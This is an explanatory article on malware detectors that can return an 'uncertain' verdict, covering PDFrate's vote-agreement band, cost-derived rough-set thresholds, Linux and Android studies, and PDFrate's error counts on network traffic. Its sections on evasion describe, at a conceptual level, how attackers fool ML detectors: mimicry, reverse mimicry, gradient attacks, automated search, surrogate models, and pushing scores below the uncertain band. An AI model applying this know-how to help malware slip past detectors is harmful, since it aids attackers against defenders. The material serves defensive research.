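# Abstaining and three-way decisions in malware detection under adversarial evasion

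## Malware classifiers, the uncertain verdict and evasion attacks

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing data or encrypting a disk for ransom. Many malware detectors now use machine learning. Developers train a classifier on files known to be malicious or benign, and the classifier then labels new files as one or the other. Some detectors combine the votes of hundreds of classifiers, called an ensemble.

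When a PDF reaches such a detector by email, 43% of the classifiers might vote malicious and 57% benign. An ordinary detector follows the majority and lets the file through, just as it would a file with no malicious votes. A three-way detector can instead return the verdict "uncertain" and queue the file for a slower check by a human analyst or in a sandbox (an isolated machine that opens the file and records what happens). Whether that is better depends partly on how many harmless files split the vote in the same way, since they would all need checking too. It also depends on whether the person who made the file could have altered it so that only 5% of the classifiers voted malicious.

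### From a file to a score

A static classifier analyses a file without running it. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2018) describes static PDF detectors that work in three steps. A parser selects the relevant data, a feature extractor converts the data into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a learned function turns the list into a score. Dynamic analysis runs the file or its scripts and monitors their behaviour. It handles disguised code much better but needs far more computing power, so most detectors in the survey parse files statically.

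The features can be fairly crude. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3.2 million files that represents each Windows program as 2,568 numbers, including the file size, the frequency of each byte value and matches for 76 text patterns. Only 696 of the numbers carry any information for a PDF. The labels came from antivirus products. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after it first appeared, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products did. Joyce and colleagues discarded everything in between, so the benchmark probably lacks many of the files on which a detector would have most reason to abstain.

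PDFs need a closer look, because so much of the research on evasion uses them. A PDF has four parts:

- The header states the version of the format.
- The body holds the objects that make up the document, such as pages, fonts, images, JavaScript code and embedded files.
- The cross-reference table lists where each object sits in the file.
- The trailer tells the reader program where to start.

The program begins at the trailer and follows references from object to object, skipping any object that the table does not list. Some objects contain streams, which are blocks of data, often compressed. When someone edits a PDF, the software can append a new body, table and trailer and leave the old ones in place, so content that no longer appears on screen may remain in the file.

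A detector and a PDF reader can therefore interpret the same file differently. A detector that only scans the raw bytes will count objects that the reader ignores and miss anything inside a compressed stream. PDFrate, a research detector that many of the attacks target, works this way. Šrndić and Laskov write in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* that PDFrate's developers knowingly gave up completeness for speed and simplicity.

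According to Maiorca and colleagues, malicious PDFs peaked between 2010 and 2014, after which Office documents overtook them. Researchers kept studying PDFs partly because the format is easy to modify.

### Trees, hyperplanes and votes

A decision tree classifies a file by a series of tests on its features, such as whether it has more than two JavaScript objects, until it reaches a leaf marked malicious or benign. A random forest contains hundreds or thousands of these trees. To make the trees differ, each is trained on its own random draw of the training files, and only a random subset of features is considered at each branching. PDFrate, for example, has 1,000 trees and considers 43 of its 202 features at each branching. The vote share is the fraction of trees that vote malicious.

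A support vector machine (SVM) has no votes to count. It places a boundary, called a hyperplane, between the two classes and scores a file by which side it falls on and how far away. In the linear case the score is g(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of features, w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant; a positive score means malicious. Take an invented SVM with a weight of 0.8 for each JavaScript object, −0.1 for each font and a constant of −1. A file with three JavaScript objects and four fonts scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 1 = 1.0, so it is malicious. Add eleven fonts and the score drops to −0.1, although the JavaScript is all still there. Nonlinear SVMs replace the weighted sum with a comparison between the new file and selected training files:

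g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

Here k measures how similar the new file is to training file xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 if xᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and αᵢ is the weight xᵢ received in training.

A forest usually applies a single threshold at 50%, so a file with 51% of the votes gets the same verdict as a file with 99%, and the operator never learns that the first vote was nearly tied. In 2016, Smutz and Stavrou's *When a Tree Falls* proposed using the split itself as information. They reasoned that trees mostly agree about files that resemble the training data. On files far from that data, each tree extrapolates from its own subset, and the votes scatter. A split vote therefore suggests that the training data support neither answer very well. In most of their experiments, the uncertain band ran from 25% to 75%, so a definite verdict required a "mutual agreement" A of at least 0.5, where A = 2|v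 − 0.5| and v is the vote share. The PDF with 43 malicious votes in 100 has an agreement of only 0.14.

The inference is weaker in the other direction, from agreement among the trees to a reliable verdict. The trees classify a file only by its features, so if the features miss the malicious part, every tree can classify the file as benign. Smutz and Stavrou make a similar point when they say that the method's success depends on features that resist tampering.

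### Error rates when malware is rare

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that a detector calls malicious, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it calls malicious. A third verdict adds the uncertain rate, the share of files that land in the uncertain band, and makes the first two rates ambiguous. Suppose a detector receives 1,000 benign files and calls 990 benign, 8 uncertain and 2 malicious. Its false positive rate is 0.2% if uncertain files do not count as errors and 1% if they do. Moving files into the band can therefore cut the reported false positive rate to a fifth without the detector calling any more benign files benign, so the rate means little unless the reader knows how uncertain files were counted.

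Small rates can still produce a lot of work. Among 100,000 PDFs that Smutz and Stavrou took from a real network, 273 were malicious. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, give the performance of the EMBER2024 model on its test set as a 94.48% detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. That test set consists mostly of Windows programs, so carrying the figures over to network PDFs is only an illustration, but the arithmetic is telling:

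| | Files | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 273 | 258 |
| Benign | 99,727 | 997 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,255 |

Only about one alarm in five is real, and if malware were ten times rarer, only about one in forty would be. In general, if m is the share of files that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is dm / (dm + f(1 − m)). People tend to overlook m when they judge a detector, which is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson argued from this that the false alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detection system.

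The uncertain verdict has the same problem. If 1% of the benign PDFs in that sample fell into the uncertain band, roughly a thousand harmless documents would go to review. The scheme needs lopsided votes on nearly all ordinary files, or a second check that takes little enough effort to run on the rest.

### The third verdict before malware detection

The idea of a classifier that can abstain is much older than the malware work. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived a general relation between an optimal system's error rate and its rejection rate.

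Chow's rule for two classes follows from comparing three costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c, and let p be the probability that the file is malicious. Calling it benign has an expected cost of p, calling it malicious costs 1 − p, and rejecting it costs c. Rejection is cheapest when p lies between c and 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as its example: above a probability of 0.8 the answer is positive, and it makes no difference whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Once c exceeds 0.5 the system should never reject, because a guess is cheaper. (If missing malware costs more than blocking a harmless file, the two thresholds are no longer symmetrical.)

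The vote share is not the probability that a file is malicious. There is no guarantee that 43 out of 100 files with a vote share of 43% are malicious, especially when an attacker is shaping files to influence the vote. If the vote share were a probability, an uncertain band from 25% to 75% would suit an operator who considers a mistake four times as bad as a review.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to reject a file. One is ambiguity, where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region, for example because the classes overlap there. The other is novelty, where the file is unlike anything in training, and the paper lists deliberately misleading inputs among its causes. A split vote could come from either. The paper also separates rejectors that examine the input independently of the classifier from those that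 depend on the classifier's output. Vote counting is the dependent kind, so it is easy to add to an existing ensemble, but an attacker who gets the trees to agree that malware is benign evades both the classifier and the rejector.

Smutz and Stavrou built on work that used agreement among classifiers for a different purpose. In *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009) used it to detect when a filter for spam blogs had become outdated. Spammers change their tactics, so the training data gradually stop being representative, a problem called concept drift, and labelling new examples by hand is expensive. Chinavle and colleagues trained five classifiers on blogs from 2005, each on a different kind of feature (the text, the outgoing links, the HTML tags and so on), and ran them on blogs from 2006. After every 100 blogs, they measured how often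 each pair of classifiers gave the same label. If a pair's agreement had dropped below 95% of its starting level, they retrained both classifiers, using the ensemble's own verdicts in place of true labels.

Without retraining, the ensemble finished at 93% accuracy. When Chinavle and colleagues retrained only the pairs with low agreement, it reached 95.04% with an average of 17.6 retrainings. Retraining every classifier each time gave 95.14% with 65 retrainings. On this one pair of small datasets, falling agreement was a decent sign of falling accuracy. Chinavle and colleagues conceded that two classifiers can agree and both be wrong, and relied on a larger, more diverse set of classifiers to guard against this. Smutz and Stavrou measured agreement across a whole ensemble on a single file, rather than between pairs of classifiers over many items, and marked files with low agreement for review.

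### Evasion attacks and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, someone changes a malicious file so that a trained detector no longer classifies it as malicious, but the file still does its harm. Against a three-way detector, evasion is strong if the detector classifies the file as benign, and weak if it classifies the file as uncertain, in which case the slower check may still catch it.

Four evasion methods recur in the literature. In a mimicry attack, the attacker adds features of benign files to a malicious file without changing its harmful content. The added features move the score towards benign, as the extra fonts did in the SVM example.

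In reverse mimicry, the attacker starts with a benign file and hides malicious content in it, changing as little as possible so that the features still look like those of the original document.

A gradient-based attack calculates which changes to the features would lower the score fastest and makes those changes step by step. It needs a score that varies smoothly, such as an SVM's, rather than one that jumps between values, such as a decision tree's.

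An automated search generates many random variants of a malicious file, keeps the promising ones and varies those again. It needs the detector's score for each variant and a separate test that the variant still works as malware, but it doesn't need access to the detector's internals.

An attacker has good reason to aim well past the threshold, because a slight adjustment to the threshold can easily stop a file that barely crosses it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) made this point in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013. Their attack therefore looks for the lowest score it can reach within a limit on how far the file may change. An uncertain band in effect makes the threshold adjustment permanent, and it works best against attackers who stop as soon as they have crossed 50%.

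Automated tools have made evasion easy to attempt. Košťál and Jureček ran a set of generators on Windows malware and report evasion rates of 98.35% and 92.20% on two collections, against a classifier trained on the 2018 edition of EMBER. Those rates probably overstate how well the generators work, because the same classifier caught only 42.1% and 73.4% of the unmodified source files.

An attack's success depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Šrndić and Laskov divide this knowledge into the features (F), the training data (T) and the classification algorithm with its settings (C). An attack labelled FT assumes an attacker who knows the features and the training data but has little idea of the algorithm. They tested only the four of the eight possible combinations that include F, because in 2014 they knew of no technique for an attacker without it. The attack in *Automatically Evading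 Classifiers* (Xu, Qi and Evans, 2016) used only a rough idea of the likely features and the classifier's score for each submitted variant.

Other researchers distinguish white-box attacks, where the attacker knows everything about the classifier, from black-box attacks, where the attacker can only submit files and see the response. The response varies between papers. Xu and colleagues assume the attacker sees a numerical score, while Košťál and Jureček use "black-box" for an attacker who sees only "benign" or "malware".

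Attackers who cannot inspect the detector, or who fear that repeated probing will expose them, can train a surrogate model on files similar to the detector's training data. They refine the attack against the surrogate offline and send the real detector only the finished file. This often works because different learning methods pick up similar regularities from similar data. The surrogate can even be a different type of model. Šrndić and Laskov, for example, attacked an SVM in place of PDFrate's random forest so that they could use gradients.

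The same shortcut makes it harder to show that a defence works. Files tuned to fool a single SVM may split a forest's votes only because nobody tuned them against the forest. An adaptive attacker who knows about the uncertain band and can test each attempt on the defended system or a faithful copy would keep changing the file until the vote share fell below 25%.

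## Setting two thresholds from the costs of error: Linux and Android studies

Chow's rule gives every wrong answer the same cost, so its uncertain band is always symmetrical around 50%. In malware detection, different errors rarely do equal harm. Blocking a legitimate invoice is an annoyance, while missing one piece of ransomware can shut down a company. Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, developed a more general theory called three-way decisions, in which two thresholds follow from six separate costs.

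Yao's three options are to accept a hypothesis, reject it or defer the decision. Here the hypothesis is that a file is malicious, so accepting it means blocking the file. According to the University of Regina's *A Theory of Three-way Decisions*, the idea grew out of rough sets, a mathematical method for classifying things from incomplete information. A rough set treats files with identical features as one group, since no rule based on those features could separate them. If all the training files in a group are malicious, the group belongs to the positive region, and if none are, it belongs to the negative region. Mixed groups form the boundary, where the decision is deferred.

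More information shrinks the boundary. Ur Rehman, Azam and colleagues (2017) give an example in *A three-way approach for protein function classification* with eight proteins, some of which perform a certain function. When only each protein's location in the cell is known, all eight fall in the boundary. Adding the number of proteins each one interacts with leaves three there, and a third feature is enough to classify those. For a suspicious file, the extra information would come from a sandbox or an analyst.

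Requiring unanimity is too strict for real data, because one mislabelled file can move a group of thousands into the boundary. Probabilistic rough sets instead use the malicious fraction of the group to estimate p, the probability that a new file in the group is malicious. They classify the file as malicious if p is above an upper threshold α, classify it as benign if p is below a lower threshold β, and defer the decision if p is in between.

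### Deriving α and β

In *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, Liu, Yao and Li (2011) show how to calculate the two thresholds from the costs of error. Each cost λ has two subscripts, the first for the verdict (P for positive, B for boundary, N for negative) and the second for the truth (P or N). The example below uses invented costs of 1 for a review, 10 for blocking a benign file and 100 for missing a malicious one.

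| Verdict | File is malicious | File is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | λPP = 0 | λPN = 10 |
| Uncertain | λBP = 1 | λBN = 1 |
| Benign | λNP = 100 | λNN = 0 |

The expected cost of each verdict is then:

- Malicious: λPP·p + λPN(1 − p)
- Uncertain: λBP·p + λBN(1 − p)
- Benign: λNP·p + λNN(1 − p)

Blocking is cheaper than reviewing when (λPN − λBN)(1 − p) is less than (λBP − λPP)p. The left side is what a review would save if the file turned out to be benign, and the right side is what it would waste if the file turned out to be malicious. Solving for p gives the upper threshold, and comparing "uncertain" with "benign" in the same way gives the lower one:

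α = (λPN − λBN) / [(λPN − λBN) + (λBP − λPP)]

β = (λBN − λNN) / [(λBN − λNN) + (λNP − λBP)]

In the example, α = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 and β = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. A file with a 30% chance of being malicious has an expected cost of 7 if the detector blocks it, 30 if it lets the file through and 1 if it sends the file to review. The detector lets a file through unchecked only if its chance of being malicious is below 1%.

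When correct verdicts cost nothing, the thresholds simplify to α = 1 − r/b and β = r/m, where r is the cost of a review, b the cost of blocking a benign file and m the cost of missing a malicious one. The band between them disappears once r exceeds bm/(b + m), which is about 9.1 here. Beyond that point, the operator should use a single threshold, at a 9.1% probability that a file is malicious.

The 25% to 75% band used with PDFrate is optimal only if b and m both equal 4r, the same ratio as under Chow's rule. With the costs in the table, both thresholds would lead to decisions with higher expected costs than a review, especially the lower one. Labeling a file benign when it has a 20% chance of being malicious has an expected cost of 20, compared with 1 for a review. Blocking a file with an 80% chance of being malicious has an expected cost of 2.

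Detectors are designed to limit reviews because they take resources. *SLIFER* (2024), a detector for Windows programs, matches each file against known patterns, then runs a static classifier, and keeps emulation, a resource-intensive form of dynamic analysis, for the harder files. Reviews can also be wrong. Suppose the sandbox in the example misses 5% of malicious files. Sending a malicious file to review then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. This lowers α from 0.9 to 0.6, so it makes sense to block many suspicious files without review, while β hardly changes.

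Liu and colleagues regard estimating the costs as a main difficulty of the method, and their case study shows how much the decisions depend on those estimates. They assigned invented revenues and costs to eight types of oilfield and got values of α from 0.20 to 0.65. At a 35% chance of oil, an investor using the resulting thresholds would invest in two types, investigate three and decline three.

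### When the score is not a probability

The thresholds also depend on p being a real probability. A forest's vote share may not be one, because it measures how much the trees agree. Suppose 1,000 training files have identical features and 600 of them are malicious. Malicious files will be the majority in nearly every tree's random sample, so nearly every tree will classify a new file with those features as malicious. Its vote share will be close to 100%, although its chance of being malicious is 60%.

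The mix of files in training can distort the score even more. Suppose a detector is trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign PDFs, and its scores are accurate for that mix. In the network sample from Smutz and Stavrou, only 273 PDFs in 100,000 were malicious, so the odds that any given file is malicious are about 365 times lower than in training. A score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then corresponds to a probability of 2.4%. With the costs in the table, a file with that score belongs in the review queue. Blocking it would take a score of 99.97%, which a forest of 1,000 trees can reach only with a unanimous vote.

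Operators can correct for both problems by calibrating the detector. They run it on labelled files from their own network, measure the fraction that is malicious at each score and use that fraction as p. This works as long as future files resemble the calibration sample. Concept drift makes them differ gradually, and an attacker can make them differ at once.

Suppose 10,000 files in the calibration sample had vote shares below 5%, and 10 of them were malicious. That rate, 0.1%, is well below β, so the detector calls such files benign. An attacker then sends 500 malicious files, each modified until its vote share falls below 5%. The group now contains 510 malicious files out of 10,500, or 4.9%, and at that rate the operator should review every file in it. The detector still calls them all benign because it was calibrated on files from before the attack. Even if someone discovers the attack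 and recalibrates the detector, it cannot separate the 500 files from the rest by vote share, so the operator would also have to review nearly 10,000 harmless files.

### Thresholds without costs: Linux system calls

Some rough-set methods avoid estimating costs by choosing the thresholds from the training data. In *A three-way decision making approach to malware analysis using probabilistic rough sets*, Nauman, Azam and JingTao Yao (2016) applied two of these methods to Linux programs. Their detector classifies a program by its system calls, which are requests for the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. In 2015 they had illustrated the approach with calls from one vulnerable Linux application. The 2016 experiments used the UNM dataset, a collection of system-call traces from the University of New Mexico.

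Game-theoretic rough sets choose thresholds through a game between competing aims, as Ur Rehman, Azam, JingTao Yao and colleagues describe. One player might represent accuracy, the share of definite verdicts that are right, and the other generality, the share of cases that get a definite verdict. The game can start at α = 1 and β = 0, where only unanimous groups get a definite verdict. Each player moves by changing the thresholds, such as by lowering α or raising β, and its payoff is the measure it represents. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player would gain by changing only its own. The algorithm then repeats the game from the new thresholds until the results meet a preset standard.

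Information-theoretic rough sets look for the thresholds that leave the least uncertainty about the true labels. If a fraction q of the cases in a region is malicious, the region's uncertainty is its entropy:

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A region's entropy is 0 when all its cases have the same label and 1 when they are evenly split. The method weights each region's entropy by the region's share of the cases, adds up the three results and searches for the α and β that give the lowest total.

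In an invented set of 1,000 traces, one group of 400 is 2% malicious, a group of 200 is 50% malicious and the other 400 are 98% malicious. Deferring on the middle group gives a total uncertainty of 0.31, while classifying it as malicious along with the last group gives 0.46, so the method defers. The detector is then right about 98% of the traces on which it gives a definite verdict, compared with 88.4% when it has to decide on all of them. But its coverage (the share of traces with a definite verdict) falls from 100% to 80%, and it is no better at recognising malware.

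Nauman and colleagues concluded that their experiments supported three-way decisions. That is plausible, but a detector that can skip the hard cases will almost always be more accurate on the rest. It is more useful to compare the errors avoided with the reviews added, which requires the costs that these methods leave out. Entropy weights a missed malicious program and a blocked benign one equally. In the example, the method calls the first group benign because 98% of it is benign. With the costs in the table, letting those 400 traces through would cost 800 in missed malware, while reviewing them would cost 400.

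The UNM traces also date from the 1990s, so nobody designed the malicious ones to evade a rough-set detector.

### Android apps and evolved malware patterns

Jerbi, Chelly Dagdia and colleagues combined three-way decisions with a search that produces new malware patterns during training in *Cognitively Inspired Three-Way Decision Making and Bi-Level Evolutionary Optimization* (2024). They knew of only one earlier three-way malware detector, by Nauman and colleagues, which suggests that the rough-set work and Smutz and Stavrou's vote-counting work developed with little contact.

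The RS-BMD detector uses sequences of API calls, which are an Android app's requests to the system's built-in functions. Training uses two evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly mix and mutate candidate solutions and keep the best. The upper one evolves detection rules, such as "malicious if patterns 301, 35 and 405 occur together, or patterns 21 and 211 do". The lower one evolves artificial malicious patterns that the current rules miss. A rule's score depends equally on how well it handles real malicious patterns and how many artificial ones it detects, so the rules have to adapt as the artificial patterns change.

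The detector uses rough sets at both levels. When two artificial patterns contain the same calls but have opposite labels, it discards them as inconsistent. It removed 212,000 patterns this way and kept 256,000. A similar check sorts the rules into "certain" ones, which call an app malicious or benign, and "possible" ones, which lead to an abstention. The scheme doesn't use error costs and has no α or β for an operator to set.

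When RS-BMD abstains, it shows the phone's owner a "safety index" for the rule that matched, and the owner decides whether to install the app. In the paper's example, a rule that classified 2,340 of the 3,000 training apps correctly has an index of 78%. Only 31% of the possible rules have an index above 50%. A low index is hard to interpret because the paper first defines the index as a share of the apps the rule covers, but then divides by the whole training set. Under the second definition, a rule that covers only a few apps would have a low index even if it were always right about them.

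A user is also a much weaker reviewer than a sandbox. If users in the earlier cost example installed half of the malicious apps referred to them and all of the benign ones, α would fall to 0.15 and β would rise to 0.02. The detector would then block apps across most of the old uncertain band.

Jerbi and colleagues trained on 2,000 malicious and 1,000 benign apps and reported 98.51% accuracy in cross-validation. They also tested on Drebin, a separate set of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps, and reported 96.76% accuracy. The ten commercial antivirus engines in their comparison scored between 45% and 67%.

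Those Drebin figures are difficult to interpret. Labeling every app in the full collection benign would be 95.7% accurate, so the engines that scored 45% to 67% must have been tested on a different mix, perhaps only the malicious apps. The false positive rate is also unclear, because it is 2.77% in the main comparison but 2.74% and 1.72% in other passages. The 1.72% figure looks like the rate of missed malware.

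The detector's predecessor is a better guide to the value of the third verdict. Jerbi, Chelly Dagdia and colleagues (2022), in *Malware Evolution and Detection Based on the Variable Precision Rough Set Model*, presented ProRSDet, which uses a similar pair of evolutionary algorithms and filters the artificial patterns but labels every app malicious or benign. In the 2024 comparison, ProRSDet had an accuracy of 96.66% and a false positive rate of 3.69%. RS-BMD improved accuracy by a tenth of a point and lowered false positives by about a quarter. Some of that improvement may come from the new filter on the rules, and some from abstaining on difficult apps. The share of apps left uncertain would help to separate the two effects, but the 2024 paper counts rules instead of apps. About 37% of the rules are "possible", which could mean that the detector abstains on half of all apps or on almost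 none.

The search attacks the rules as they develop, but the evolved variants do not test them against an adaptive attacker. The variants are lists of API calls, and nobody built them into apps to check that they were still harmful. The rough-set filter only checks that the labels are consistent. The search also favours patterns that resemble known malware and differ from benign apps, whereas a mimicry attacker would try to make malware resemble benign apps. Most importantly, the variants were used in training, so a rule's success in detecting them is little evidence of how it would handle a new attack on the finished detector.

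An adaptive attacker would also account for abstentions. Jerbi and colleagues describe a classification step in which the detector checks the possible rules before the certain ones. An app that matches both a possible rule and a certain malicious rule would then be referred to the user instead of being blocked, so adding the right harmless calls might be enough for weak evasion. Their paper's conclusion implies the opposite order, which would close this gap. A proper test would freeze the rules, let an attacker who knows them modify working malware, and count separately the apps that get a benign verdict and those that are only referred to the user.

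## PDFrate on ordinary network traffic: the uncertain band and false positives

Jerbi and colleagues did not report how many apps their detector left undecided, so it is hard to say how much work its third verdict would create. Smutz and Stavrou counted the undecided files when they tested PDFrate on 100,000 PDFs from a real network. The uncertain band cut false positives by almost two thirds but sent hundreds of harmless documents to review.

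### How PDFrate scores a document

*Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012) describes the original PDFrate detector. Its 202 features come from pattern matches in a PDF's raw bytes. Many are counts, such as the number of font or JavaScript markers. Others include the total number of pixels in all the images and the position of the last layout box in the file. For text fields such as the author and the title, PDFrate records properties such as the number of characters and ignores the wording. Smutz and Stavrou wanted features that would still work when attackers changed names or switched to a new software flaw.

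Many of the features overlap. When Smutz and Stavrou removed the six most influential ones, the error rate on their training collection rose only from 0.14% to 0.29%. This overlap probably also helps trees that rely on different features vote the same way on an ordinary document.

The PDFrate website offers the same detector with different training sets. The Contagio classifier was trained on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign PDFs from a public research collection. The University classifier was trained on more than 100,000 PDFs compiled by researchers at George Mason University, who have not published the list.

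The uncertain verdict needs no extra computation, since PDFrate counts the votes anyway. Any added cost comes from the reviews.

### From votes to verdicts

*Discerning Machine Learning Degradation via Ensemble Classifier Mutual Agreement Analysis* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2015) explains mutual agreement, A = 2|v − 0.5|, with an example. If 80% of the trees vote malicious, the 20% that vote benign cancel out 20% that vote malicious, and the remaining 60% is the agreement.

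An operator chooses an agreement threshold t, and the detector gives a definite verdict only when A is at least t. Solving for v gives the edges of the uncertain band:

lower edge = (1 − t) / 2

upper edge = (1 + t) / 2

A threshold of 50% gives a band from 25% to 75%, and a threshold of 30% gives one from 35% to 65%. Smutz and Stavrou also keep track of which side of 50% an uncertain file falls on, so that they can compare the results with an ordinary majority vote. This divides the vote shares into four regions:

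| Vote share | Three-way verdict | Majority vote | If the file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | Benign | Benign | Strong evasion |
| 25–50% | Uncertain | Benign | Weak evasion |
| 50–75% | Uncertain | Malicious | Weak evasion |
| 75–100% | Malicious | Malicious | Detected |

The scheme depends on trees disagreeing about files that differ from the training data. Suppose the malicious PDFs in training had JavaScript and few fonts, while the benign ones had many fonts and no JavaScript. If a new PDF has plenty of both, the training data gives no basis for deciding which feature should count more. Trees that test for JavaScript first will tend to vote malicious, while trees that test for fonts first will tend to vote benign.

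In their conference talk, Smutz and Stavrou called this "extrapolation noise". As evidence, they compared the first 25 trees of the Contagio forest on nine sets of evasive PDFs. A tree that beat the forest's average on one set often did worse on another, and no tree was consistently good or bad, as one would expect if each were guessing in its own way.

Trees don't always disagree about a file that is far from the training data, though. If a tree's last test is whether a file has more than two JavaScript objects, a file with three ends up in the same leaf as a file with 3,000. Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, point out that the outermost leaves extend without limit, which tends to make forests overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. They trained forests on simulated points inside a square and found that the forests remained confident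 well outside it. PDFrate's 202 features leave more room for conflict than the two in those simulations. Still, a split vote is better evidence of conflicting features than of distance, because a very strange PDF can get a nearly unanimous vote if its features all point to the same class.

### The test on 100,000 documents

Smutz and Stavrou started with 110,000 PDFs that a network monitor had collected from web and email traffic. They randomly split these into 100,000 for testing and 10,000 for retraining. They labeled the files by scanning them with many antivirus engines months after collection. The test set had 273 malicious files, and the retraining set had 24.

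The files probably come from the same campus traffic as the 2012 study, since both collections contain exactly 297 malicious PDFs. For that study, Smutz and Stavrou gathered most of their documents over about six days at a large university. They also added 11 malicious PDFs from targeted attacks on the same organisation, which they collected over 18 months.

The two classifiers scored the test set as follows:

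| Classifier | Files | 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagio | 99,727 benign | 98,076 | 1,408 | 203 | 40 |
| Contagio | 273 malicious | 0 | 0 | 19 | 254 |
| University | 99,727 benign | 99,217 | 360 | 95 | 55 |
| University | 273 malicious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 273 |

With a majority vote, the University classifier calls 150 benign files malicious, a false positive rate of 0.150%. The uncertain band moves 95 of them to the review queue and leaves 55 false positives, which lowers the rate to 0.0552% if uncertain files do not count as errors. But the band also includes 360 benign files that the majority vote had classified correctly. The queue therefore holds 455 files, all of them benign, or 0.456% of the benign files. If uncertain files count as errors, the rate rises to 0.51%.

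| University classifier | Majority vote | With the uncertain band |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 423 | 328 |
| Malicious files among the alarms | 273 (65%) | 273 (83%) |
| Files in the review queue | 0 | 455 |
| Malicious files in the queue | 0 | 0 |
| Alarms and reviews together | 423 | 783 |

Alarms become more trustworthy, but the operator has 85% more files to examine. If the operator examines every file outside the benign region, only 35% of those files are malicious.

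A single threshold at 75% would have produced the same 55 false alarms and 273 detections on this traffic, without a review queue. The reviews guard against malicious files that would score between 25% and 75%, such as most of the mimicry attacks that Smutz and Stavrou tried separately. Under the invented costs from the previous section (1 for a review, 10 for blocking a benign file and 100 for missing a malicious one), the queue costs 455, and each malicious file it catches saves 99. It would therefore have to catch at least five malicious files that the 75% threshold would miss to lower the total cost.

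The band helps the Contagio classifier more. Its false positives fall from 243 to 40, and the share of alarms that are real rises from 53% to 86%. A single threshold at 75% would miss 19 malicious files, which the band sends to review instead. But the review queue holds 1,630 files, so a reviewer would have to check about 86 for each malicious one.

The University classifier's results may somewhat overstate its accuracy on new files. Smutz and Stavrou last retrained it in October 2013, probably after they had collected the test traffic, and without a list of its training files, nobody can rule out that some of them were also in the test. The 150 false positives were almost certainly new to the classifier. PDFrate's trees keep splitting until each leaf contains only one class, so a tree normally classifies its own training files correctly, and each training file normally goes to about 63%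 of the trees, which is enough to win a majority vote. But many of the files that the classifier scored correctly may have been in its training data.

### Widening and narrowing the band

Smutz and Stavrou repeated the University test at agreement thresholds from 0% to 100%. The rates below are for benign files, and uncertain files do not count as false positives.

| Agreement threshold | Uncertain band | False positive rate | Uncertain rate | Malicious files in the band |
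|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 0.150% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 45–55% | 0.128% | 0.0592% | 0 |
| 30% | 35–65% | 0.0832% | 0.256% | 0 |
| 50% | 25–75% | 0.0552% | 0.456% | 0 |
| 60% | 20–80% | 0.0331% | 0.618% | 1 |
| 70% | 15–85% | 0.0291% | 0.825% | 1 |
| 90% | 5–95% | 0.0120% | 3.01% | 1 |
| 100% | 0–100% | 0% | 46.4% | 12 |

Each step up to a threshold of 60% adds roughly three to seven benign files to the review queue for every false alarm it avoids. Going from 60% to 70% adds about 200 files and avoids only four more false alarms, or about 50 reviews for each. If a false alarm is counted as ten times as bad as a review, 60% is the best threshold tested, slightly ahead of 50%.

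Requiring unanimity would not work, because nearly half of the benign documents get at least one malicious vote. Still, 97% of all benign documents have a vote share of 5% or less.

Mutual agreement is symmetrical, so raising the threshold moves both edges of the band. An operator could instead set them separately, as in Yao's method. In this test, all the avoided false alarms came from the upper half of the band, while 360 of the 455 reviews came from the lower half. A band from 50% to 75% would have left 95 files to review, but it would have let through most of the mimicry attacks that the full band catches.

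### Newer files from VirusTotal

The 2015 report describes a harder test, with more recent files and much more malware. Smutz and Stavrou took 12,000 PDFs from VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines. The set had 500 benign and 500 malicious files from each month from November 2013 to October 2014, the year after the University classifier's last retraining. They counted a file as malicious if at least three engines flagged it.

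The University classifier's false positive rate fell from 0.22% with a majority vote to 0.08% with the band, not counting uncertain files as errors. The share of malware classified as benign fell from 3.57% to 1.58%. But the band sent 442 files, 3.68% of the total, to review. Of these, 282 were malicious, and a majority vote would have let 120 of them through. These results support the band much more strongly than the campus test does, because the reviews would have caught malware that the majority vote missed.

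Half of this sample is malicious, however, so the make-up of its queue is a poor guide to that of an ordinary network. The uncertain rate among benign files is more relevant. It is 2.7%, almost six times the campus figure. This may be because people are more likely to upload documents that look suspicious, or because the campus files resembled the University training set more closely. If ordinary traffic were as hard to classify as the uploads, about 2,700 of every 100,000 harmless files would go into the queue.

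The Contagio classifier performed poorly. Its training collection was nearly three years older than the University one, and it rated 18.9% of the files uncertain. It also classified 14% of the malware as benign with at least three quarters of the trees in agreement, so those files fell outside the uncertain band and would not be sent for review.

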